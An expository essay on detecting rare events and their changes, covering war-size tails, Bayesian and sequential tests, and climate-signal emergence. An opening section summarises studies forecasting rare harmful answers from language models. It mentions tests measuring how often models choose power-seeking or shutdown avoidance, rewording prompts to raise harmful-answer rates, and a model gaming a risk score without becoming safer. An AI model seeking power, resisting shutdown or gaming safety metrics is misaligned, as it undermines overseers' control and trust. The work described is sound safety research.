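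### Rare behaviours of language models

AI developers face a version of the same problem. They might test a language model on a thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may happen every day in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, treat each test question as a possible near miss. A question that gets a safe answer may still have some chance of getting a harmful one, and that chance is measurable. Their method works as follows:

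1. For each test question, measure the probability p that the model responds in the unwanted way.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer questions, for example the worst in 100,000.

A straight line here means the scores have an exponential tail, as the logarithms of war sizes do, and the line's slope corresponds to θ.

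They tested this on several versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, where most of them worked. In some tests, they asked the model for information about dangerous substances. In others, they varied its standing instructions and measured how often it chose options such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

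| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful answer to the worst question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions that would often draw out a harmful keyword, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in use, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to an unwanted choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the worst question, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while the log-normal forecast was too low 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

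Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set of questions too. Going from a thousand test questions to a billion real ones means extending a forecast by a factor of a million. They also drew the test questions and the questions standing in for real use from the same source. Real users' questions won't come from that source, and people who want a harmful answer change their questions until something works.

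*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows why the forecast can be much too low. If one question in several hundred is of an unusually dangerous kind, a small test set will probably contain none of them, and the forecast will reflect only the ordinary ones. In tests that used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply began with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60. An AI model wrote the questions in the 2025 tests on dangerous substances from one simple instruction per substance, so they may have included fewer rare kinds.

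They correct a poor forecast by retraining the model until the forecast fits, an option that researchers who study wars or earthquakes don't have. In their two main experiments, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The largest model they trained was small by current standards, and most of the tests were artificial. They also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

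Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. This takes many samples when harmful answers are rare, but their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer than repeatedly asking the same question. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when asked once, and to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

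They then used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded questions to forecast the worst case among the other 70 per cent, with good results. This test was easier than it sounds, because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one and the random split put versions of nearly every original question in both.

With these methods, a developer can look for a change without waiting for extreme events, by putting the same questions to an old model and a new one on the same afternoon. Precision is still a problem. With ten top scores for each model, taken from separate sets of questions, the slopes would have to differ by a factor of about 3.5 for a test to have 80 per cent power. Using more of the scores would help if the line stays straight. However, these methods mostly measure single answers, whereas an AI agent breaks into a computer system through a long series of actions, and nobody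 has yet shown that the line holds for those.

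## Updating beliefs about the tail one event at a time

A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the tail index θ and updates it after every war, rather than waiting for enough events to run a significance test. This gives a current estimate and forecast however short the record.

### A gamma prior for θ

The calculation is short because the logarithm of a war's size, relative to the threshold, follows an exponential distribution with rate *θ*. A gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*, which has mean *a*/*b*, conveniently describes beliefs about *θ*. This prior is conjugate, meaning the updated beliefs also follow a gamma distribution. After *n* wars whose log sizes add up to *S*, the shape is *a* + *n* and the rate is *b* + *S*. In effect, the prior is equivalent to *a* extra wars whose log sizes add up to *b*.

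Suppose someone starts with a = 2 and b = 4. Then θ has a mean of 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.09 and 1.19. The table shows how these beliefs change with the five wars used earlier, which had a threshold of 10,000 deaths.

| War | Log size | Shape | Rate | Mean of θ | Chance that the next war kills ten million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 13% |
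| 12,000 dead | 0.18 | 3 | 4.18 | 0.72 | 5.4% |
| 20,000 dead | 0.69 | 4 | 4.88 | 0.82 | 2.9% |
| 35,000 dead | 1.25 | 5 | 6.13 | 0.82 | 2.3% |
| 90,000 dead | 2.20 | 6 | 8.33 | 0.72 | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 dead | 4.61 | 7 | 12.93 | 0.54 | 5.0% |

The order of the wars affects what people believe along the way, but not the last row. A war lowers the mean of θ, making the tail look heavier, only if its log size is greater than 1 divided by the current mean. At θ = 0.53, the war must be more than 6.6 times the threshold, and only 37 per cent of wars are that large. Each of the other 63 per cent makes the tail look slightly lighter, until a very large war reverses the trend.

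Each new event changes the estimate only slightly when the record is long. If one more war were added to Clauset's 51, a war just above his threshold of 7,061 deaths would raise the estimate from 0.53 to 0.54, while one as deadly as the Second World War would lower it to 0.50 instead.

### Why uncertainty about θ fattens the forecast

The last column of the table averages the power law over every value of θ, weighted by how plausible each value is. With the threshold written as u, the average is:

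P(next war ≥ x) = [1 + ln(x/u)/(b + S)]^−(a + n)

If a and b are both zero, the forecast depends only on the data. With few wars, the formula gives a higher chance of a very large war than the ordinary power law does, but it approaches the power law as the number of wars grows and the estimate of θ stays the same. The table uses Clauset's threshold and assumes an estimate of 0.53 throughout.

| Battle deaths | θ known to be 0.53 | Estimate from 51 wars | Estimate from 10 wars |
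|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 1 million or more | 7.2% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 16.6 million or more (Second World War) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 billion or more | 0.19% | 0.27% | 0.76% |

Uncertainty about θ makes the forecast's tail fatter because lowering θ raises the chance of a very large war by more than raising θ by the same amount reduces it. If θ is 0.46, one standard error below the estimate, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 2.8 per cent. If θ is 0.60, one standard error above, the chance is 0.9 per cent. The average of the two is 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent at the estimate itself, and the relative gap widens for larger wars.

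Averaging over θ also shortens the expected wait for a war as deadly as the Second World War from 217 years to 186. The wait in Clauset's simulations is 161 years, so averaging closes a little over half of the gap.

### Weitzman's argument and a reply

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) makes a general argument from the same effect. If a quantity follows a bell curve of known spread, extreme values are negligibly rare. If we have to learn the spread from n observations, the forecast follows Student's t distribution, whose tail is a power law with exponent n + k, where k reflects the strength of prior knowledge. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law for any finite n.

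For wars, 1/θ is the spread of the log sizes, so learning θ from data has the same effect. The predictive distribution has a power-law tail instead of an exponential one for log sizes, and a tail heavier than any power law for sizes.

In Weitzman's model, as consumption collapses, the value of one more unit of it grows exponentially with the fall in log consumption, while the probability of the fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The product grows without limit, so people would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. To get a finite amount, he sets a floor under consumption, based on the value that society places on its own survival. The amount then depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows.

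If θ for terrorist attacks is known to be 1.4, the average attack above the threshold kills 3.5 times the threshold. If θ is an estimate, the average is infinite however many attacks there are, because the gamma distribution always leaves some probability that θ is below 1. With Clauset and Woodard's 994 attacks, that probability is less than 1 in 10²⁰, but it still makes the average infinite.

A ceiling on deaths makes the average finite, but the average then depends on where the ceiling is set, which is the problem that concerned Weitzman. If no war can kill more than 8 billion people, the average war above Clauset's threshold kills about 10 million when θ is known to be 0.53, 15 million when θ is estimated from 51 wars, and 46 million when it is estimated from ten. Lowering the ceiling to 800 million cuts these averages to about 4, 5 and 10 million, so the ceiling matters at least as much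 as the number of wars in the data.

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong. In his simplified version, the result is infinite only if the coefficient of risk aversion is at least one more than the tail exponent of the economic losses. He also objected to the assumption that a total loss of consumption is infinitely bad, because it implies that the world should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000.

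Nordhaus also objects to how Weitzman reached a 1 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 20°C. Weitzman started by averaging the upper limits from 22 studies, which Nordhaus compares to averaging a margin of error from 10 observations with one from 10,000. The resulting margin is 18 times too wide, because the small sample should hardly count. The gamma calculation avoids this mistake by adding up the counts and the log sizes. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue for a ceiling of about 12°C per doubling. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not settle the matter, because the damage at such temperatures is almost unknown.

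The most direct evidence in the reply is Nordhaus's analysis of ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15 per cent, the tail exponent is about 4.2, so Weitzman's infinity would require risk aversion above 5, far higher than the 2 he usually assumes. For falls of more than 70 per cent, the exponent is only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75.

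About ten independent observations would give that standard error, so the reply also depends on a parameter estimated from very few events. With ten observations, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the true exponent is below 1, where the theorem would hold at a risk aversion of 2. Ten overstates the number of independent observations, because Nordhaus's ten-year periods overlap and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. I think he shows that the infinity isn't a reason to abandon ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but he doesn't show that the far tail is thin.

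### Adding up evidence war by war

Updating can also compare two specific claims, that θ is unchanged or that it is now r times its old value. Each new war of size x multiplies the odds in favour of a change by:

r × (x/u)^−(r − 1)θ

A war just above the threshold doubles the odds that the tail exponent has risen from 0.53 to 1.06. A war with about 26,000 dead leaves the odds unchanged, and one as deadly as the Second World War divides them by about 30, which roughly cancels the effect of five of the smallest wars. Because one war can at most double the odds, moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes at least five wars.

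If the change is real, each war adds ln r + 1/r − 1 to the log odds on average. The table divides ln 20 by this amount and assumes one war every three and a half years.

| Ratio r | Average added per war | Wars needed for odds of 20 to 1 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.023 | 130 | 460 |
| 1.5 | 0.072 | 42 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 16 | 57 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 7 | 25 |

Actual waits would vary widely around these averages. For a doubling, the standard deviation is about ten wars.

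The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of test, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. The tester can check the result after every event without the extra false alarms that repeated checking would cause in an ordinary test. If θ has not changed and the old value is correct, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 5 per cent, however long the test runs.

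Sixteen wars is fewer than the 33 that an ordinary test needs on each side of a known date to detect a doubling, but nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that we know both the old and new values of θ. With the same assumption, an ordinary one-sided test needs about 14 later wars for 80 per cent power, or 40 if r is 1.5. Wald's test has the same error rates and needs an average of roughly 10 and 26 wars respectively if it also stops when the evidence favours no change. The waits in the table are longer because they assume that testing continues until it detects a change.

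An error in the old value can also invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the test is designed to detect a rise by a factor of 1.5 from 0.53, but θ has always been 0.66. Evidence for a rise will tend to accumulate, and the test will eventually signal a change that never happened. The value 0.66 is inside the 95 per cent confidence interval for Clauset's 51 wars.

Hjort's proposed break in 1965, where θ rises from 0.45 to 0.93, shows how much these assumptions matter. The table gives the odds that θ changed. The calculation starts from even odds and treats the date as fixed in advance.

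| Assumption about θ | Odds from the data |
|---|---|
| It either stayed at 0.45 or doubled | 19 to 1 for a change |
| It either stayed at 0.53 or doubled | 6 to 1 for a change |
| Unknown in both periods, gamma prior with a = 2 and b = 4 | 3 to 1 for a change |
| Unknown in both periods, very vague gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 against a change |

The last two rows average the likelihood over all the values of θ that the prior allows. For a period with n wars and total log size S, the average is proportional to:

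b^a × Γ(a + n) / [Γ(a) × (b + S)^(a + n)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. A model with a break multiplies the averages for the two periods, and the odds compare that product with the average for all 51 wars together. The vague prior has a mean of 10 for θ, so most of its weight is on values far from those in any war record. This lowers the average twice in the model with a break, once for each period, so the odds turn against a change even though the data are the same.

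New wars can also change the odds quickly. Adding the war in Ukraine, with 200,000 battle deaths, lowers them from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

### How quickly anyone could notice a change

The calculations above assume that any change came before the first war counted. Someone who follows wars as they happen has to allow for a change that has not come yet. Under a rule from E. S. Page (1954), the tester keeps a running total of the log evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a set limit. The resets stop decades of evidence for the old regime from hiding a new one.

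Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit on how well any such rule can do. Suppose false alarms must be at least γ events apart on average. When γ is large, the average delay before a real change triggers the alarm, in the worst case, is at least about:

ln γ / (ln r + 1/r − 1) events

Page's rule comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. If we accept one false alarm per thousand years, γ is about 280 wars, and the delay is about 29 wars (100 years) for a doubling of θ and about 78 wars (280 years) for a ratio of 1.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 12 wars to the delay for a doubling, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. No method can do much better than the limit, which depends on how much information each war carries. We can shorten the delay further only by finding more events or accepting more false alarms.

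### Letting the date of the break vary

Page's rule needs a specific new value of θ. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by tracking the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. Applied to war sizes, the method works as follows:

1. For every possible run length, keep a probability, a count of the wars in the run and the sum of their log sizes.
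2. When a new war occurs, use the gamma forecast to calculate how likely its size was under each run length.
3. Move a fixed share of the probability, called the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, which means that a break has just happened. The rest moves to runs that are one war longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and add the new war to the counts and sums.

The hazard rate is the prior chance of a break at each step. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) uses it to adjust sensitivity, since a higher rate makes the method find breaks sooner. A hazard rate of 1 in 50 wars implies a break about every 177 years. The prior odds against a break at any one date are then about 50 to 1, and it takes about 20 wars to overcome them if θ doubles. One or two possible breaks in a record are too few to show whether 1 in 50 is the right rate.

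A single huge war can also make the method falsely signal a break. Suppose it compares a long run of 51 wars with a new run that starts from the prior with a = 2 and b = 4. The forecast for the new run has a much fatter tail, so a war as deadly as the Second World War doubles the odds of a break, while a war just above the threshold barely changes them.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on the dates of coal-mine explosions that killed at least ten men between 1851 and 1962. They used a hazard of 1 in 1,000 weeks, or about one break every 19 years, and a gamma prior with a mean of one explosion per week, although the record has only about one every 30 weeks. The prior carries only as much weight as one week of data, so the data soon outweigh it, but each new run still starts with an expected rate that is far too high, which slows the detection of a fall in the rate. They marked the Coal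 Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on their plot of the results, but did not test whether safety changed then.

### The probability that conventional war has declined

The gamma prior also works for the arrival rate λ, where a is a number of wars and b is a number of years. Spagat and colleagues used it on the Project Mars list alongside their frequency tests. They centred their prior for the rate after 1950 on the earlier rate, then updated it with the 49 wars from 1951 to 2011. They measured decline as the chance that a rate drawn at random from the updated distribution is lower than one drawn from the prior.

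| Baseline | Rate in the baseline | Chance of decline, Spagat and colleagues | Chance of decline with the periods kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 to 1950 | 1.34 wars a year | 0.91 | Over 0.999 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.04 wars a year | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The last column treats the two periods as separate records, each with its own rate, and gives the probability that the later rate is lower. These probabilities are higher than those of Spagat and colleagues because their updated beliefs combine the old wars with the new ones. Updating a prior worth all 203 earlier wars in 151 years with 49 wars in 61 years gives 252 wars in 212 years. Comparing this combined record with the prior gives a probability of 0.90, and the same calculation for the shorter baseline gives 0.78, both very close to their figures. Van Weezel's probabilities are diluted in the same way. For wars of all sizes, 0.91 therefore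 understates the evidence of a decline since the 19th century.

The result becomes ambiguous for wars with more than about 30,000 killed, where Spagat and colleagues find probabilities above or below one half, depending on whether they use the high or low estimates of deaths. The choice of baseline also has the opposite effect for large wars. The Mars list has three wars with more than 100,000 killed before 1900, seven from 1900 to 1950 and four afterwards. With the periods kept separate, the chance that such wars have become rarer since 1950 is 54 per cent against a baseline of 1800 to 1950, but 89 per cent against 1900 to 1950 alone.

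Spagat and colleagues provide an online tool for trying other priors. They accept that a strong enough prior would favour no change, but say such a prior would need historical evidence to support it.

### When the prior decides the answer

A prior has less influence when there are more events to outweigh it. Suppose three people put the chance that war became rarer at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and all treat the old rates as known. The table shows their beliefs after they have seen two records. For all wars, the alternative to no change is a 40 per cent fall in the rate. This is close to the fall in the record, so the choice somewhat favours the change. For wars as deadly as the Second World War, the alternative is a 90 per cent fall from a rate of one every 161 years.

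| Belief beforehand | After the 49 Mars wars of 1951 to 2011 | After 80 years with no war as deadly as the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 15% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 93% |

The 49 wars multiply the odds of a change by more than 2,000, so the three people end up agreeing. Eighty years without another war on the scale of the Second World War multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so they still disagree almost as much as before. Even the odds that such wars have become impossible would rise by only a slightly larger factor, because there was a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in that time if nothing had changed.

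A prior belief also affects forecasts of war sizes less as more wars are observed. Suppose someone believes that θ is about 1, as confidently as if they had already seen ten wars (a = 10 and b = 10). If ten more wars then give an estimate of 0.53, this person puts the chance that the next war matches the Second World War in size at 0.9 per cent, while the data alone give 3.2 per cent. With 51 wars, the two figures are 1.4 and 1.9 per cent.

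Another hundred years without a war on that scale would raise the undecided person's belief in a decline from 61 to 73 per cent.

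## How climate science uses physical models to shorten the wait

The record of the largest wars contains so few events that what people conclude from it depends largely on their prior beliefs. Records of extreme weather often contain just as few, but climate scientists can base their prior on physics, which predicts how warming should change the weather and roughly when.

### Time of emergence

The time of emergence is the date when a predicted change becomes distinguishable from natural variability. Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, calculate it for air temperature from the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the warming that a climate model predicts for a place, estimated from how closely local temperature follows the global average. The noise is the standard deviation of yearly or half-yearly temperatures in a simulation without human influence.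 The change emerges in the first year when the ratio passes a chosen value, usually 1 or 2. At a ratio of 2, an average year is as warm as a year that used to occur once in 44 years.

They did this for 15 climate models. In much of the tropics, the median model passed a ratio of 2 before 2030, but in many places at higher latitudes it did so only after 2060. In the regions they examined closely, the models' dates spanned 30 to 60 years. The models differed in their noise as well as their warming, in some places by a factor of three.

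Studies also define emergence in other ways, and King (2024) lists several statistical techniques. The choice affects how long emergence takes. If a place warms by 0.02°C a year and its yearly temperatures have a standard deviation of 1°C, the ratio of warming to standard deviation reaches 1 after 50 years and 2 after 100. A test for a trend can find the warming sooner because it uses every year in the record. Hurricane researchers have defined emergence as the point when 95 per cent of possible records would show a rising trend, which in this example takes 43 years.

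### How long a signal in hurricane losses would take

In 2010, Bender and colleagues projected that Atlantic hurricanes would become fewer overall by 2100, but that those in categories 4 and 5, the strongest, would become 81 per cent more frequent. To estimate when this effect would show up in American losses if the projection were right, Ryan Crompton, Roger Pielke and John McAneney simulated many future loss records, using 106 years of past losses adjusted for growth in population, wealth and prices. Pielke (2011), in *Signals of Anthropogenic Climate Change in Disaster Data*, reports that the effect would take 260 years to emerge under the average of 18 climate models, and between 120 and 550 years under other projections.

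Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, used a different method to estimate how long a change in hurricane damage would take to emerge. For each of four climate models, he simulated 5,000 storms that reach the American coast, in both the late-20th-century climate and a warmer one a century later. He ran the storms over a map of insured property and built 1,000 possible hundred-year loss records for each model. The change emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years in three of the models. In the fourth, damage fell slightly, and the change had not emerged after 200 years.

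Both studies say that a signal has emerged when fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated records have a falling trend. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. At that point the true trend is 1.645 standard errors above zero, exactly the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so the test would detect it only half the time. For a steady trend and bell-shaped noise, the wait is:

years = (5.7 × noise / yearly signal)^(2/3)

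For 80 per cent power, 5.7 becomes 8.6 and the wait is about a third longer.

| Projection | Years until the signal emerges | Years for 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| Crompton and co-authors, shortest | 120 | 160 |
| Crompton and co-authors, 18 models | 260 | 340 |
| Crompton and co-authors, longest | 550 | 720 |
| Emanuel, fastest model | 40 | 53 |
| Emanuel, second model | 113 | 150 |
| Emanuel, third model | 170 | 220 |

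The formula also explains most of the spread. Pielke reports that the 18-model projection implies a 30 per cent increase in potential damage, while the model behind the 550-year figure implies a 9 per cent decrease. A signal 3.3 times smaller should take 2.2 times as long to emerge, or 580 years.

Emanuel gives several reasons for his shorter waits. He used different climate models, which Pielke says projected much larger changes. Crompton and his co-authors also assumed that storms reaching land change in proportion to storms over the whole Atlantic. They sorted storms into only five categories, which misses any strengthening within a category, including the open-ended category 5. The choice of climate model probably matters most. Emanuel's three waits, all calculated with the same method, range from 40 to 170 years, which by the formula corresponds to a ninefold difference in signal relative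 to noise.

Neither study counts slow natural cycles in the Atlantic as noise, which makes their estimated waits too short if nobody can predict or correct for those cycles. Emanuel also leaves out flooding and sea-level rise. Including them could strengthen the signal, so Emanuel's estimated wait could be too short or too long.

### Deciding before the signal emerges

Emanuel argues that people who have to plan should not rely on the emergence date. In his fastest model, the range of likely accumulated damage after 25 years already differs clearly from the range in an unchanged climate. By the formula, a trend test would detect the change then only about 20 per cent of the time. A builder or insurer who waited for a statistically significant result would spend decades using odds that, according to the model, are out of date.

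That argument depends on the model's accuracy. After 25 years, losses in the 18-model projection would have risen by about 10 per cent, which might not change anyone's plans. Crompton and his co-authors conclude that people should not treat an expensive hurricane season as evidence of climate change or use it to justify cutting emissions, which they think there are far better reasons to do. They also recommend spending more on reducing disaster risk. Both positions can be right, because people can have reason to expect a change in losses before past losses can prove it.

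### Three ways to shorten the wait

The most direct way to shorten the wait is to measure something closer to the cause than losses. Bender and colleagues estimated that their projected rise in strong storms would take 60 years or more to show up in storm records, compared with 260 years in losses. If it took 60, the signal in storm records would be about nine times as strong, relative to the noise, as the signal in losses. Most storms do little damage, so losses depend on the few that hit an expensive stretch of coast at full strength. Emanuel found that changing the damage assumed for a given wind speed did not alter one model's 113-year wait. Tom Knutson, one of Bender's co-authors, said that damage is not the first place to look for a signal.

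Researchers can also study the conditions that produce storms. *Recalibrating Risk* (Liu, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of these conditions. Potential intensity is the strongest wind that the ocean and atmosphere could support at a given place, and a genesis index measures how favourable conditions are for storms to form. Both can be calculated for every month and place, including those without a storm. The researchers fitted trends in both measures from 1980 to 2025, then simulated storms for a world 1.2°C warmer than before industrialisation, which is close to the present. Average yearly simulated losses were 15 per cent higher than in the 1980 to 2025 climate, and 44 per cent higher at 2°C of warming. A rise at that pace would still take well over a century to detect in loss records as noisy as Crompton's.

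This faster method has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues extend the whole trend since 1980 into the future, but they acknowledge that falling aerosol pollution caused part of the Atlantic's warming, and that part won't continue indefinitely. Their genesis index has a correlation of 0.72 with the yearly number of storms, so it leaves a good deal of the variation unexplained. They found larger increases than earlier studies did.

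The second way is to pool many places. Averaging reduces the noise, so, as Hawkins and Sutton note, a trend usually emerges earlier in a region's average temperature than at a typical point in it. If eight places had the same trend and independent noise, the noise in their average would be 2.8 times smaller and the wait would halve. But neighbouring places have similar weather, so their noise is correlated. If every pair of places had a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them would reduce the noise no more than averaging two independent places.

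The third way is to look for a predicted pattern. Suppose a model predicts that rainfall will rise in ten regions and fall by the same amount in ten others. The average over all twenty would not change, so a test on it would find nothing. If we reverse the sign of the change in the ten drying regions before averaging, all twenty contribute to the signal. Climate scientists do this with detailed maps and give more weight to places with less noise. The result is a scaling factor, which is 0 if the predicted pattern is absent and 1 if it is as strong as the model predicts.

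The weights matter because the largest change is often not the clearest. Climate Lab Book's *From the familiar to the unknown* gives the example of the Americas, where the north has warmed more than the tropics but tropical warming stands out more clearly from natural variability.

A predicted pattern also gives the date and direction the change should have, so researchers don't have to search for a break date. In tests for a change in war sizes, that search nearly doubles the number of events needed.

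### Attributing a single heatwave

A physical model can also estimate how much human influence changed the odds of one particular event. In the first well-known study of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen examined the European heatwave of 2003. The method works as follows:

1. Define the event. They used the average summer temperature over a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean, and a threshold that only the summer of 2003 had exceeded since 1851.
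2. Simulate the factual world, with greenhouse gases and other human influences as well as changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions.
3. Simulate the counterfactual world, with only the sun and volcanoes.
4. Compare both with the observed temperature record and adjust the size of the simulated changes to fit it.
5. Estimate the probability of passing the threshold in each world, and divide the factual probability by the counterfactual one. This is the probability ratio.

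They concluded with more than 90 per cent confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

Simulations can supply the events that the record lacks. Suppose the chance of an extreme summer is 1 in 1,000 in the counterfactual world and 1 in 250 in the factual one. A thousand simulated years of each would produce about one such summer in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 years of each, the counts would be about 20 and 80, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from 2.4 to 6.5. If the chance had only doubled, detecting the change would take about 25,000 years of each, far longer than any thermometer record. More simulation reduces only the random error. If the model gives summers too little natural variability, the estimated ratio will be wrong however many years are simulated.

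Warming can make an extreme event much more likely long before the warming itself stands out from year-to-year variation. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve, a summer three standard deviations above the mean happens about once in 740 years. Warming of half a standard deviation has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.5, yet it makes that summer 4.6 times as likely. Probabilities in a heavy tail change much less. If every war became twice as deadly, a war as deadly as the Second World War would become only 1.4 times as likely. Event attribution suits heatwaves partly because temperature has a thin tail.

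Researchers also pick a heatwave that has just happened, which is similar to starting the long peace just after 1945. This distorts a ratio less than a single probability, because the same threshold applies to both worlds, but the ratio usually still grows as the threshold rises.

### How well tests detect changes in extreme rainfall

Rainfall is a harder case than temperature because it varies more and its tail is heavier. In *Detection probability of trends in rare events*, Frei and Schar (2001) simulated 100-year records of seasonal counts and checked how often a trend test found the trend they had put in. When the frequency of wet days rose by a factor of 1.5 over the century, the test found the rise 60 per cent of the time for once-in-30-day events, but only 20 per cent of the time for once-in-100-day events.

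*Climate dynamics and extreme precipitation and flood events in Central Europe* (Frei, Davies and colleagues, 2000) contains more of these calculations. Frei's *Statistical Limitations for Diagnosing Changes in Extremes from Climate Model Simulations* contains similar ones for comparing two climate simulations.

| Data | How rare the event is | Change in frequency | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
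| 100-year record, one season | Once in 10 days | 1.4 times | Over 80% |
| 100-year record, one season | Once in 30 days | 1.4 times | 40% |
| 100-year record, one season | Once in 365 days | 1.4 times | Under 10% |
| 100-year record, one season | Once in 365 days | Doubling | 20% |
| Two 30-year simulations | Once in 5 years | Doubling | About 50% |
| Two 30-year simulations | Once in 50 years | Doubling | Under 20% |
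| Two 90-year simulations | Once in 5 years | Doubling | Over 90% |
| Two 90-year simulations | Once in 50 years | Tripling | Under 50% |

In a century, an event that occurs once every 365 days on average happens about 25 times in each season, yet a test would fail to detect a doubling of its frequency four times out of five. Flood-producing storms are far rarer, so changes in their frequency are even harder to detect.

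Frei and colleagues therefore advise testing for trends in moderately heavy rain. At 113 Swiss stations with records from 1901 to 1994, once-in-30-day rainfall became 20 to 80 per cent more frequent in autumn and winter, and about a third of the stations showed a significant rise. That is close to the roughly 40 per cent we would expect if the frequency had risen 1.4-fold everywhere. Most trends in rarer events were not significant.

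Moderate rain is probably a better guide to extreme rain than small wars are to large ones, because the same physical process should change both moderate and extreme rain. Air holds about 7 per cent more moisture for each degree of warming, so a given storm should drop more rain. In a regional climate model with 2°C of warming and 15 per cent more moisture, weak rainfall changed little, and the heavier the event, the more its frequency increased. A rise in moderate rainfall should therefore understate the rise in extremes.

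### The record needed for a rainfall tail

The shape of the tail takes even longer to measure than the frequency of events. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, fitted curves to the rainfall on the wettest day of each year at 15,137 stations worldwide. Their shape parameter γ is 1/θ, so a positive value means a power-law tail. They estimate that the true γ averages 0.114, which makes θ about 8.8 and the tail much lighter than the tail for wars.

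In records of 40 to 50 years, 28 per cent of stations gave a γ of zero or below, which would mean a thinner tail than a power law. In records longer than 120 years, 9 per cent did. In the study, a curve extended through these percentages implies that the wrong sign would disappear after about 226 years. That is probably too optimistic, because the study's own formulas for the average and spread of the estimates imply that about 7 per cent of stations would still give a negative value with records that long.

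Short records also make the tail look lighter than it is, just as small samples of wars do. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) provides corrections for this bias, which otherwise leads engineers to underestimate extreme rain.

A single station's record is too short to detect a change in the shape parameter, γ. With 100 years of data, the sampling error in γ is about 0.084. Detecting a rise from 0.114 to 0.2 with 80 per cent power would take roughly 1,500 years of data before the change and 1,500 after it.

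Physics gives researchers an easier change to test for. Suppose the rainfall on a station's wettest day of the year follows a curve with a location of 60 mm, a scale of 20 mm and a shape of 0.114, close to the typical values in the survey. If one degree of warming adds 7 per cent to every downpour, the rain that used to fall once in 100 years now falls once in about 70, while the shape stays the same. Detecting this change by counting such days at one station would take about 5,100 years, even if the old rate were known exactly. With 113 independent stations it would take about 45 years. Real stations are not independent, because one storm soaks many of them, so a real network of that size would take between 45 and 5,100 years.

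### Which extremes have emerged

The latest full assessment from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, was published in 2021. It concluded that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense over most land since the 1950s, mainly because of human influence, and that heavy rain has become more frequent and intense over most land areas with enough data. In individual regions, it found that changes in extreme heat had emerged from natural variability, but it gave low confidence to the same conclusion for heavy rain, river floods and tropical cyclones. The global and regional findings on heavy rain differ partly because pooling many regions can reveal a trend that natural variability hides in each one.

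Some smaller regions do show a signal. Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020), in *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, found that the signal was emerging faster in extreme rainfall than in average rainfall over many parts of the United Kingdom.

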